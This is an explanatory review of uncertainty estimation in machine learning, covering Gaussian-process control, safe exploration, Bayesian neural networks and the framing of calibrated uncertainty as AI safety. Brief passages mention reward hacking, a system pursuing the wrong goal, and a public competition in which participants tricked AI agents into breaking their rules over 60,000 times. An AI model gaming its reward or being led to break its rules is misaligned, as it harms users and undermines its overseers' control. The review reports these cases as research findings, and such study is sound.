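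The penalty for a state at distance d from the target is 1 − exp(−d²/σc²), where σc sets how quickly the penalty rises with distance. PILCO averages this penalty over the predicted distributions, computes exactly how the average changes with each of the controller's parameters, and adjusts the parameters to lower the average. It then runs the improved controller once on the real system, adds the new data and starts again.

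Uncertainty changes which plans look good. Take a one-dimensional state and σc = 1. A state predicted with certainty to be 3 units from the target has a cost of 0.9999. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 2, the expected cost falls to 0.88 because the state might be near the target. For a state predicted to be exactly on target, the same uncertainty raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.67. The planner therefore favours unfamiliar regions when far from the target and predictable ones when close to it.

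Deisenroth and Rasmussen tested PILCO on a real cart with a freely swinging pendulum. The controller, which had 305 adjustable parameters, had to push the cart back and forth to swing the pendulum up and balance it. PILCO learned the task in a handful of trials, using 17.5 seconds of interaction in total. Every other method they found that had learned the task from scratch needed at least ten times as much. PILCO also learned to control a simulated robotic unicycle, whose state consisted of 12 numbers. After about 20 trials and 30 seconds of experience, its controller kept the unicycle upright in about 93% of 1,000 test runs.

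To test whether the uncertainty mattered, PILCO's developers ran a simulated version of the cart task in which they kept the Gaussian process's mean prediction but discarded its variance. PILCO failed to learn. The first random trials had not come near the upright position, so the planner had to rely on confident but essentially useless predictions about states it had no data on. This comparison is unusually direct evidence because the two versions differ only in whether the planner uses the model's uncertainty.

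The paper states the method's limits. PILCO finds a controller that no small change would improve, but this may not be the best one. If none of the predicted states comes near the target, the cost function gives no direction for improvement and learning stalls. PILCO also treats model error as independent noise at each step, which can understate the uncertainty because a wrong model tends to be wrong in the same way every time. Moment matching usually overstates the uncertainty, and in simulation the predictions were usually not overconfident. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) extended the method to noisy sensors.

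### Exploring within safe limits

PILCO needed little experience, but it did nothing to avoid accidents. The simulated unicycle quickly fell over in each of its five initial random trials. With a patient or an expensive machine, even the first trials have to be safe.

SafeOpt, an algorithm published in 2015, uses a Gaussian process's error bars to decide which settings are safe to test. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024), its uses include tuning robot controllers and automated deep brain stimulation, and researchers have used a related method to tune a particle accelerator. The user supplies at least one setting known to be safe, a threshold that performance must not fall below, and a limit on how quickly performance can change from one setting to another. The algorithm then calculates a lower bound for each setting, equal to the mean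 minus β standard deviations. If the bound at a safe setting is 2, the threshold is 0 and performance changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, every setting within half a unit of it is also safe. SafeOpt considers the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region, and tests the one with the widest error bar.

The guarantee depends on β, and the theory's formula for β requires a limit on how complex the unknown function is relative to the kernel. That limit is very hard to know in practice, and as far as Fiedler and colleagues could tell, every implementation had used a heuristic instead, often a fixed number such as 2, 3 or 4. They tested β = 2 on 100 simulated functions, with 10,000 data sets for each, and gave the Gaussian process the correct kernel and length-scale. On average, the function left its bounds somewhere in 27% of the data sets. They then ran SafeOpt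 10,000 times on one simulated function, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. Their own variant bases its safety guarantee on the limit on how quickly performance can change. They consider this limit easier for an engineer to judge, but the guarantee still fails if the limit is wrong.

The choice of kernel can also make the error bars unreliable. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) uses a Gaussian process that keeps learning while it explores, and compares several kernels on a simple simulated system. Models with kernels from the squared exponential family predicted accurately, but their error bars contained the true value only about 34% of the time. A Matérn kernel made larger errors, but its error bars contained the true value 74.5% of the time. An engineer who chose between these kernels on accuracy alone would therefore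 get the less reliable error bars.

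## How was uncertainty carried over to neural networks?

The Bayesian average over every setting of a neural network's weights takes too much arithmetic to compute exactly. A small network with 13 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output has 751 weights, so trying only ten values for each would mean scoring 10⁷⁵¹ networks. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 25 million weights. In the Cambridge doctoral thesis *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, Antorán Cabiscol (2024) argues that Bayesian inference and modern networks are poorly suited to each other basically because there are too many hypotheses to score.

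Gaussian process regression has an exact formula for its average. A neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so no such formula exists, and researchers replace the posterior with an approximation they can compute.

### A Gaussian around one trained network

Training normally ends at a single setting θ* that minimises a loss L(θ), made up of the errors on the data and a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay. For the usual choices of loss, the error term is a negative log-likelihood and weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior. In that case exp(−L(θ)) is proportional to the posterior, and ordinary training finds its peak. The Laplace approximation, an eighteenth-century technique that MacKay brought to neural networks, fits a Gaussian there:

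p(θ | D) ≈ N(θ*, H⁻¹)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss at θ*. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data constrain that weight tightly and its variance is small.

Suppose a coin with a uniform prior on its bias lands heads 7 times in 10. The Laplace approximation is centred at 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.145, compared with 0.131 for the exact posterior. With 9 heads in 10, it puts about 15% of its probability on biases above 1, which are impossible. A neural network's posterior has many peaks, and the approximation describes only the one that training reached.

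MacKay (1992), in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, used the approximation to correct a classifier's confidence. If the network's raw score for one of two classes is a, the conventional probability is σ(a), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns scores into probabilities. If the score also has variance s², averaging over it gives approximately

σ(a / √(1 + πs²/8))

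A score of 4 means 98% confidence if the weights are certain. If uncertainty about the weights gives the score a standard deviation of 4, the confidence falls to 81%. Accounting for this uncertainty moves the probability towards 50% but never past it, so it lowers the confidence without changing the answer.

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so it has 564,001 for the small network above and 625 trillion for ResNet-50, which is far too many to store.

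### Sampling, and networks of infinite width

Neal wanted to avoid the Gaussian assumption. His *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method* showed that a computer could draw settings of the weights from the posterior itself, so that their average prediction comes as close to the exact one as computing time allows. The method treats the weights as the position of a frictionless ball rolling over a landscape whose height is the loss. The computer gives the ball a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the stopping point by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulated motion. It records the position and pushes again. In the long run, the ball visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Neal found that this worked better than simple random walks and got good results from large networks on small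 data sets. However, every small step requires computing the slope of the loss over the whole training set, and it is hard to tell when the ball has travelled long enough.

Neal's result about infinite width concerns the prior. Take a network with one hidden layer of H units:

f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ h(x; uⱼ)

Before training, all the weights are random, so the output is a sum of H independent random terms with the same distribution. If the variance of each output weight vⱼ is ω²/H, the total variance stays fixed as H grows. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs then become jointly Gaussian, so the infinite network is a Gaussian process with the kernel

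k(x, x′) = σ_b² + ω² E[h(x; u) h(x′; u)]

where σ_b² is the variance of the constant b. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, worked out this average for two common kinds of hidden unit. Anyone could then make predictions with an infinite network by matrix arithmetic, which is in some ways easier than using a finite one. In his simulations, a finite network usually needed hundreds of hidden units to perform like its infinite counterpart, although ten were sometimes enough.

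The kernel also shows how a network extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs. S-shaped hidden units flatten out when their input is large, so far from the origin Williams's kernel for them depends almost entirely on the angle between two inputs and hardly at all on the distance between them. One measurement far out in some direction nearly determines the prediction for every point farther out in that direction, and the error bars there do not widen as they did with the squared exponential kernel.

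### Variational inference and probabilistic backpropagation

Variational inference turns the problem into one of optimisation. The researcher chooses a family of simple distributions q(θ), often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts their means and variances to bring q as close as possible to the posterior. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) under q and is zero only when the two distributions match. The posterior is unknown, but minimising the divergence from it is equivalent to minimising

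−E_q[log p(D | θ)] + KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

This contains only the likelihood and the prior. The first term is small when weights drawn from q fit the data, and the second grows as q moves away from the prior.

Treating the weights as independent can hide the uncertainty that matters most. Suppose a model takes readings from two thermometers that always agreed during training. The data constrain the sum of their weights tightly but the difference only loosely. If each weight has a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.95, the sum has a variance of 0.1 and the difference 3.9. The closest pair of independent Gaussians gives both the sum and the difference a variance of 0.195. If one thermometer later breaks and the readings diverge, the prediction will depend on the difference, and the approximation understates its variance by a factor of 20.

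Researchers had tried variational methods on neural networks since 1993, but with limited success, according to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015). Blundell and colleagues published a version in 2015 that performed as well as conventional dropout, but it took longer to train and doubled the number of parameters by storing a mean and a variance for every weight.

Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, also gave each weight its own Gaussian but needed no random samples. Ordinary backpropagation passes an example forward through the network to find the error, then passes derivatives backward to adjust the weights. Their method passes means and variances forward. A hidden unit that sets negative values to zero turns a Gaussian into something else, so the method uses moment matching,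 as PILCO did. At the end it computes Z, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The derivatives of log Z then update each weight's mean m and variance v:

m_new = m + v × ∂log Z/∂m

v_new = v − v² × [(∂log Z/∂m)² − 2 ∂log Z/∂v]

Suppose a weight has mean 0 and variance 1, and a direct measurement of it, with noise variance 1, gives 2. The formulas give a new mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, which is the exact Bayesian answer. The variance also sets the step size, so a weight that is already known precisely barely moves, and there is no learning rate to tune. In a real network the answer is no longer exact, because each layer adds an approximation.

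### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout, which switches off a random selection of hidden units for each training example, was already a standard way to reduce overfitting. Engineers normally turn it off after training and scale down the weights to compensate, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on.

Their argument begins with an observation about matrices. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting to zero the column of weights that carries its output to the next layer. Dropout with a learned weight matrix M therefore amounts to using a random matrix

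W = M × diag(z)

in which each entry of z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Gal and Ghahramani took this random matrix as their variational distribution q, with the entries of M as the quantities to adjust.

They then wrote out the variational objective for this q. Its first term is a sum over the training examples, and each example contributes an average over random matrices. A single random matrix gives an unbiased estimate of that average, and one pass through the network with dropout supplies it. The second term, the divergence from a Gaussian prior, comes out approximately as a constant times the sum of the squared weights, which is weight decay. After rescaling, the objective is the one that engineers were already minimising:

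(1/N) Σₙ E(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λ Σᵢ (‖Mᵢ‖² + ‖bᵢ‖²)

Here E is the error on one example, N is the number of examples, i runs over the layers, the bᵢ are the constants added in each layer, and λ sets the strength of the weight decay. The two forms match if the noise in the data has precision τ = pl²/(2Nλ), where precision is one over the variance and l is the prior's length-scale. The Bayesian model behind the derivation is a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes in which the output of each is the input to the next. A distribution with a lump of probability at exactly zero has infinite KL divergence from any Gaussian, so the derivation replaces the lumps with very narrow Gaussians.

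The resulting algorithm is short.

1. Train a network with dropout before every weight layer and with weight decay.
2. For a new input, run the network T times with dropout still on, switching off a fresh random selection of units each time.
3. Take the average of the T outputs as the prediction.
4. Take the spread of the outputs, plus the noise variance 1/τ, as the variance of the prediction.

In symbols,

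mean = (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ

variance = 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − mean²

If five passes through the network give 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6, their mean is 2.2 and their variance is 0.08. Adding a noise variance of 0.05 gives a total variance of 0.13, or a standard deviation of about 0.36. A classifier's probabilities can be averaged over the passes in the same way.

The method spread because it was easy to adopt. It changed neither the network nor the training, so anyone with a network trained with dropout could get uncertainty estimates without retraining it. About ten passes through the network gave a reasonable estimate, and suitable hardware could run them in parallel. In its developers' tests on ten standard regression data sets, dropout gave the correct answers higher probability on average than both an older variational method and probabilistic backpropagation. Its typical error was lower or equal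 on nine of the ten.

Another experiment trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and tested their predictions well beyond the end of the record. Conventional dropout gave a senseless value with no indication that it was unreliable. Monte Carlo dropout was also wrong, but its error bars widened in networks whose hidden units keep growing with their input. In a network with S-shaped units, the uncertainty stayed bounded, as Williams's kernel would suggest.

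Gal and Ghahramani then trained a classifier on handwritten digits and showed it a 1 that they gradually rotated. At some angles, the network labelled the image a 5. A single pass sometimes gave that label a high probability, but the probability varied widely between passes. Gal and Ghahramani suggested that a system should ask a person in such cases, and gave post offices and nuclear power plants as examples. Gal's doctoral thesis later presented handing such decisions to a person as a matter of AI safety.

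One objection is that dropout can leave the spread of the weights unchanged as data accumulate, whereas a real posterior narrows. In a model with a single weight m that dropout keeps with probability p, the sampled weights have a variance of m²p(1 − p). For m = 1 and p = 0.9, that is 0.09 whether the model has learned from ten examples or ten million. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, made the general point that any sensible approximation to the posterior must depend on the data, and that a dropout rate chosen in advance does not. Gal and Ghahramani had some evidence to the contrary from their carbon dioxide experiment, in which networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 began training with different amounts of uncertainty but ended with almost the same amount.

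### Separating noise from ignorance

Monte Carlo dropout assumes the same noise everywhere. A camera judging distance has more trouble with a reflective surface than with a textured one, and Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, let the network learn such differences. Their network has two outputs for each pixel, a prediction ŷ and a noise variance σ̂². Nobody has to label the noise, because the loss teaches it:

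½ (y − ŷ)² / σ̂² + ½ log σ̂²

Suppose the squared error on an example is 4. If the network predicts a noise variance of 1, the loss is 2.0. A variance of 4 lowers the loss to 1.19, but a variance of 100 raises it to 2.32. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so the network learns to predict how large its errors will be. It also learns less from examples for which it predicts high noise, which reduces the effect of bad labels.

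With dropout on, T passes then give two separate terms:

variance = [(1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ)²] + (1/T) Σₜ σ̂ₜ²

The bracket measures how much the predictions vary between passes, which is epistemic uncertainty. The last term is the average predicted noise, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Kendall and Gal trained networks to estimate depth, using portions of different sizes from a set of outdoor photographs, then tested them on more outdoor photographs and on indoor ones.

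| Training data | Test images | Noise term | Model term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the set | Outdoor | 0.51 | 7.73 |
| Half of the set | Outdoor | 0.52 | 4.38 |
| The whole set | Outdoor | 0.49 | 2.78 |
| A quarter of the set | Indoor | 0.39 | 15.0 |
| The whole set | Indoor | 0.46 | 4.87 |

The model term fell as the training data grew and rose on unfamiliar images, while the noise term hardly changed. This is how the two kinds of uncertainty should behave. But the network trained on all the data gave a model term of 4.87 for indoor scenes, close to the 4.38 that the network trained on half of it gave for ordinary outdoor scenes. The values can't be compared between networks, so a threshold for raising an alarm has to be set for each one. The two terms were also less cleanly separated when the task was labelling objects in street scenes. When a network trained on those scenes was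 given indoor images, its model term rose almost ninefold, but its noise term also more than doubled.

Kendall and Gal qualified the idea that dropout provides uncertainty estimates with almost no extra computation. Their network took 150 milliseconds to process an image. It used dropout throughout, and limited memory made it hard to run the repeated passes in parallel, so 50 passes often took 50 times as long. Estimating the noise term takes only one pass. Networks with dropout in only the last few layers can repeat just those layers, which takes much less computation.

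### Measuring disagreement between hypotheses

For classification, the usual counterpart of the model term comes from earlier Cambridge work on active learning. The entropy H of a prediction measures its uncertainty in bits: a 50% chance has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has 0. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed selecting the input x that maximises

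H[y | x, D] − E_θ(H[y | x, θ])

The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual hypotheses' predictions. The difference is the mutual information between the unknown label and the model's parameters, or how much the label is expected to reveal about which hypothesis is right. The method is called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

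| Predictions of the sampled networks | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Half give 99%, half give 1% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| All give 99% | 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |

The first two rows have the same average prediction, but a label would help to choose between the networks only in the second. A method that looks for the highest entropy treats both rows alike, and may keep requesting labels for ambiguous pictures. As the last row shows, mutual information is close to zero if every sampled network is confidently wrong in the same way, so it does not reveal the error.

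The formula also saves computation. MacKay had derived an information-based criterion for choosing data in 1992. Applying such a criterion directly requires working out how each possible answer to each possible question would change the posterior, which takes 2,000 updates for 1,000 candidate images and two labels. Houlsby and colleagues' version needs only the current posterior and the entropies of the predictions. They applied it to Gaussian process classifiers and to learning people's preferences from choices between pairs of items.

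### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, all at DeepMind, offered a simpler way to obtain networks that disagree, which was to train several. Each network outputs probabilities or, for a numerical target, a mean and a variance, as in Kendall and Gal's work. The loss must be a proper scoring rule, one that gives the best average score when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Five copies train on all the data, each from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order. The networks can also train on slightly altered inputs designed to raise the loss.

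For a new input, the ensemble averages its members' predicted probabilities. When the target is a number, the ensemble's variance is the average of the noise variances its members predict plus the variance between their predicted means. Training each network on a different random sample of the data, a traditional way to make ensembles diverse, made the results worse. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and random starting weights already make the networks different enough.

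On the ten regression data sets from the dropout experiments, the ensembles gave the true answers higher probability than Monte Carlo dropout on eight, sometimes by very little. Their typical error was larger on eight of the ten, which the paper attributes to training the networks to give good probabilities rather than small errors. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one network misclassified 22.2% of images, five together 19.1% and ten 18.7%. The ensembles were also less prone than dropout to confident errors on unfamiliar kinds of image. However, five networks take five times as much training and storage as one.

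Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian and hoped it would draw attention to other non-Bayesian approaches. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the hypotheses is true and shifts weight towards the best one as data accumulate, while an ensemble keeps weighting its members equally. For the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the posterior settled on 50% when the only hypotheses were 50% and 90%, whereas an equal average of the two gives the correct 70%. This match is partly luck, since the same average would do badly on a coin that lands heads 52% of the time, but a combination can express answers that no single hypothesis contains.

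Andrew Gordon Wilson has argued that a deep ensemble is itself an approximation to Bayesian averaging, and often a better one than the methods called Bayesian. An average of only five networks is more informative if they come from separate peaks of the posterior than if they are near-copies from around one peak, as they would be if drawn from a single Gaussian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, crediting ensembles with averaging over "multiple models consistent with the training data".

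Fitting a straight line shows why the usual way of training an ensemble falls short of Bayesian inference. The loss has a single minimum, and every member reaches it from any starting point. The members therefore make identical predictions after three noisy measurements, when the posterior is still wide. Training can be changed so that each member starts from a random draw from the prior, is penalized for moving away from it, and is fitted to targets with the right amount of added noise. At least for linear models, the members then become exact samples from the posterior. The usual training, however, does not guarantee that the members disagree by the right amount.

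### The return of the Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation needs only a trained network, even one downloaded from the internet, whereas dropout and ensembles both depend on how the network was trained. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) argued in *Laplace Redux* that people avoided the approximation because they wrongly thought it slow, hard to program and inaccurate. They released software for it and reported results competitive with more popular methods, using much less computation.

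One advance was to find substitutes for the Hessian that take less computation. The most common substitute uses only first derivatives of the network's outputs, but it is still too large a table for most networks. Users therefore keep only its diagonal, compress each layer's part into two smaller tables, or treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. Keeping only the diagonal brings back the error with the two thermometers, because it discards the correlation between their weights.

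Another was to replace the network, when making predictions, with a version that is linear in the weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*)

J(x) lists how much the output changes with each weight. If the weights have covariance Σ, the linear model's output is Gaussian with mean f(x; θ*) and variance J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ. The prediction is still the original network's, and its error bar is wide wherever the output depends on combinations of weights that the data left undetermined. The linear model is also a Gaussian process, which connects the method to Cambridge's earlier work. Drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the full network can give poor results. Daxberger and colleagues attribute this to using a Hessian approximation that requires less computation but describes the linear model, not the full network. With either model, the method covers only the neighbourhood of one trained network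 and misses other peaks of the posterior that an ensemble can reach.

Even for a linear model, the computing time for an exact answer grows with the cube of either the number of weights or the number of examples times the number of outputs. For ImageNet, that product is 1.2 billion. Antorán Cabiscol instead drew samples from the posterior with stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm that trains ordinary networks. This let him apply the method to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, to his knowledge the first Bayesian inference on that scale that did not treat some of the weights as independent. He also had to resolve conflicts between the method and common practice. For example, the Laplace approximation assumes that training has reached a peak of the posterior, but training is commonly stopped before then.

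Researchers are still developing tools for this family of methods, including the software package *laplax* (2025). Antorán Cabiscol also applied his version to medical-style tomography, in which a computer reconstructs an object from X-rays taken at many angles. He used the uncertainty in the partial reconstruction to choose the next angle, which produced better images with less radiation.

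## How did calibrated uncertainty come to be presented as AI safety?

When Yarin Gal finished his Cambridge thesis in 2016, people were starting to use neural networks for decisions that could injure or kill someone. Most of the thesis is about Monte Carlo dropout and its uses. In a short section of the introduction, Gal gives AI safety as a further reason to want such a method, because a model that can report its uncertainty can help people avoid some of the harm its mistakes would cause.

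Gal acknowledged that others used the term "AI safety" differently. Most research under that name dealt with reinforcement learning, and much of it was about how to stop an agent from exploiting flaws in its own training, as in reward hacking. Gal was writing about supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and then gives an output for each new input. He was concerned with wrong outputs, such as a misread scan, which can cause harm even if the model has no goal.

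His example of the other kind of research was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an influential research agenda. The contrast was less sharp than he made it, because the agenda's five problems include distribution shift as well as reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that learns its habits in an office and is then put to work on a factory floor, where those habits may be dangerous. They wanted the robot to recognise that its surroundings had changed. They also discussed having such a system ask a person for help, but noted that in an emergency there may be no time to ask.

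### Diagnosis, driving and trading

In Gal's medical example, an expert reads a patient's scan with the help of a cancer detector. The expert makes the decision, but the software's suggestion can sway it. If the scan shows something unlike anything in the training data, the suggestion may be worthless but look like any other. With a confidence figure, the expert would know when a suggestion is little better than a guess.

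In the driving case, fixed rules depend on facts supplied by learned components. A rule against steering left when a cyclist is there does not help if the vision system has missed the cyclist. Gal cited the first death in a car with an assisted driving system, in May 2016, when the system failed to distinguish the white side of a trailer from a bright sky. He suggested that a vision system that detected its uncertainty about the two could hand the steering over to the driver.

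Gal's last group of cases included industrial plants and high-frequency trading, where one unusual order could cause a disaster. Developers of rule-based software can sometimes prove before release that a program does what they intended. Gal saw no equivalent for learned systems, so he looked for safeguards that would work while the system was running. A model could pass inputs it was uncertain about to a person, or a fast model could handle ordinary inputs and pass the rest to a slower, better one.

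An uncertainty estimate has to serve a different purpose in each of these cases. The doctor is already looking at the scan and only needs to know how much weight to give the software. The driver has to resume driving within seconds. In high-frequency trading, no person is quick enough to judge each order, so the fallback has to be automatic, such as a halt in trading.

### Machines that "tell us"

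The trailer crash also opens *Artificial intelligence*, an article published by Cambridge's Department of Engineering around October 2016. In it, Zoubin Ghahramani describes learning as going from a lot of uncertainty to less. He wants machines to be clear about where they are in that process, and "when they are unsure, we want them to tell us". One way is to build in a stage where the machine tests its own certainty. The article gives the example of the Automatic Statistician, a tool from Ghahramani's group that looks for patterns in a data set and writes a report explaining how sure it is of them.

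Adrian Weller wanted AI systems to monitor their situation, detect a change in their environment and, if they could no longer work reliably, "provide an alert and perhaps shift to a safety mode". A driverless car might decide, for instance, that heavy traffic on a foggy night requires a human driver. This is a harder demand than Ghahramani's, because a system can pass a test of its certainty on familiar data and still fail to detect that conditions have changed.

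Cambridge's Department of Engineering presented all this mainly as a matter of trust and transparency. The article switches freely between knowing how a machine reached a decision and knowing how sure it is, though it is possible to know one without the other. A doctor may be able to follow every step of a program's reasoning from a false premise, yet find a well-calibrated network impossible to follow.

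The article also connects the group's work with much larger worries about AI. Ghahramani was deputy director of the new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million project of four universities, and Weller's research on trust formed one of its projects. The centre also studied autonomous weapons and the effect of AI on democracy. At its launch, Stephen Hawking spoke about AI's power to end poverty or hasten the end of civilisation. The centre's programme now included both uncertainty estimates and the risk of human extinction, although nobody in the article claims that better estimates would prevent extinction.

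### A car that might turn

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), by McAllister, Gal and colleagues, worked out the driving case in detail. All seven authors, including Weller and Alex Kendall, were at Cambridge's engineering department. Kendall and another author, Amar Shah, founded the self-driving company Wayve the same year.

McAllister and colleagues divided a driverless car's software into three layers. The perception layer turns signals from cameras and other sensors into a description of the scene, the prediction layer estimates where other road users will go, and the decision layer chooses a route and a movement. Each layer usually passes on its best guess as if it were a fact, so an early mistake reaches the controls without being marked as doubtful. Making each component more accurate does not remove this problem. McAllister and colleagues proposed that every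 layer should take probabilities as input and pass probabilities on, and that only the final command to the car should be definite.

In their example, an oncoming car is about to turn across the driverless car's path. The perception layer detects the oncoming car but misses its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. A conventional system then has no basis for predicting a turn. The Bayesian system may make the same mistake, but it also passes on some probability that the indicator is flashing, which is enough for the decision layer to avoid the crash.

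Suppose, using invented numbers, that oncoming cars turn 90% of the time when indicating and 0.1% of the time when not, that a turn would cause a collision, and that a collision is 500 times as bad as braking unnecessarily. The car should brake whenever the chance of a turn exceeds 0.2%. If perception reports "no indicator" as a fact, the chance of a turn is 0.1% and the car drives on. If it reports a 30% chance of an indicator, the chance of a turn is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 0.1%, or about 27%, and the car brakes. But if it reports only a 0.01% chance of an indicator, the chance of a turn is about 0.11% and the car still drives on. Passing probabilities along the pipeline helps only if the component that made the mistake gave the correct answer enough probability.

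The paper illustrates its claim about crashes but does not test it. In its example, the Bayesian car avoids the collision because McAllister and colleagues assume that its perception layer is suitably uncertain. The trailer crash isn't evidence either, since nobody had shown that a Bayesian vision system would have been unsure about that trailer. Deisenroth and Rasmussen had run the right kind of test on PILCO by removing the model's uncertainty and leaving everything else the same. A similar test on a driverless car would probably have to use a simulator or count near misses, because deaths are too rare. The Department of Engineering article puts the American rate at one death per 94 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 280 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

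In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, McAllister and colleagues acknowledged large gaps in their approach. Passing uncertainty through the pipeline as a set of samples was too slow for a moving car, and finding a better representation was an open problem. They knew of no research on predicting a scene from uncertain inputs. Approximate inference could understate uncertainty, and errors from approximations and false assumptions could accumulate along the pipeline. In his slides for the conference talk on the paper, Kendall listed several of these problems but still concluded that deep learning is not enough and that safe vehicles need Bayesian deep learning, which is a stronger claim than the paper's evidence supports.

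The paper's proposals for measurement are more modest and easier to defend. It recommends that developers check the calibration of the perception and prediction layers, and judge each component by its effect on crashes, comfort and journey time. Missing a pedestrian matters more than getting a pedestrian's outline slightly wrong. The paper also warns against minimising only the probability of a collision, because a car could do that by never moving. This warning brings back the kind of problem that Gal had set aside in his thesis, since such a car has perceived the road correctly but has the wrong objective.

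### From research agenda to policy brief

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, made calibration much more prominent than *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had five years earlier. Schulman and Steinhardt cowrote both papers. The 2016 paper treated distribution shift as a problem in its own right and good uncertainty estimates as one possible way to handle it. The 2021 paper lists calibration as a research goal under monitoring, along with detecting anomalies and finding hidden functions in a model. It discusses unusual and extreme conditions under robustness and gives alignment a separate heading. Researchers who worked only on calibration could now cite a widely read agenda that counted their subject as safety research.

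Rudner and Toner (2024) brought the argument to policymakers in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Tim Rudner had been Gal's doctoral student at Oxford. They argue that a system that can detect when it is likely to fail could be useful where it performs well and "harmless in situations where it does not". For example, a chatbot could show a confidence score next to each answer, and a car could sound an alarm when it encounters a scene it cannot handle.

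Rudner and Toner then give reasons to doubt that anyone can fully build such a system. A self-driving car trained in San Francisco has probably never driven in snow. Its engineers can prepare it for snow if they know it will go to Boston, but they can't prepare it for conditions they haven't thought of, or check in advance that its uncertainty will rise in those conditions. Adding a "none of the above" option to a program that reads handwritten postcodes wouldn't solve the problem either, because the program might be shown a squashed insect, and no training set covers everything that is not a digit. Rudner and Toner recommend uncertainty estimates as an additional layer of safety, but warn against treating a confident output as proof that nothing is wrong.

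Gal's work on safety had meanwhile expanded well beyond uncertainty. According to the *Yarin Gal* page of OATML, his Oxford research group, he now advises the British government's AI Security Institute and was a research director at the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, where he founded the team working on safeguards (measures to stop people from misusing a model). The group still publishes on uncertainty, but its recent publications also address deliberate harm. One reports a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

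Ghahramani was still making the general case in August 2026, when Google DeepMind's podcast ran an episode on uncertainty in AI. The episode's description contrasts his 30 years of work on the subject with systems that give wrong answers with complete confidence. Others present new methods more cautiously. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes a technique by Peter Coveney of University College London and Wouter Edeling of CWI, the Dutch institute for mathematics and computer science, for estimating how uncertainty in a trained network's weights affects some of its predictions. Highfield presents it as a step towards more candid AI, but says it doesn't make AI trustworthy in general and nobody has yet shown it can detect a chatbot's false statements.

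### The argument in four steps

Gal, Weller, McAllister, Rudner and Toner emphasise different things, but their reasoning has a common structure:

1. AI systems cause harm by making errors.
2. Errors come with unfamiliar inputs.
3. A good uncertainty estimate rises when an input is unfamiliar.
4. A system that defers when its uncertainty is high therefore prevents the harm.

Each step is true in some cases, and the benefit depends on how often all of them are true together. Suppose a system would otherwise make 100 harmful errors a year, 80 of them on unfamiliar inputs. If the uncertainty estimate flags three-quarters of those 80, and the person who takes over corrects half of the flagged cases, deferral prevents 30 errors. The other 70 still happen, even though none of the individual figures is especially bad.

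Presenting calibrated uncertainty as AI safety assumes that harm comes from error. That is true of a misread scan or an unseen trailer, but not of an AI agent that competently does what a criminal asks, or of a system that correctly predicts the effects of its actions but pursues the wrong goal.

Many errors come with unfamiliar inputs, but a model can also be wrong about things it has seen thousands of times. Rudner and Toner give the example of an early version of ChatGPT, which named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, then the sailfish, then the falcon again, though both animals are well known. Sometimes the input is too noisy, and a separate estimate of noise can flag the problem. A false assumption is worse, because more data can make the model more confident in the wrong answer, as happened with the coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

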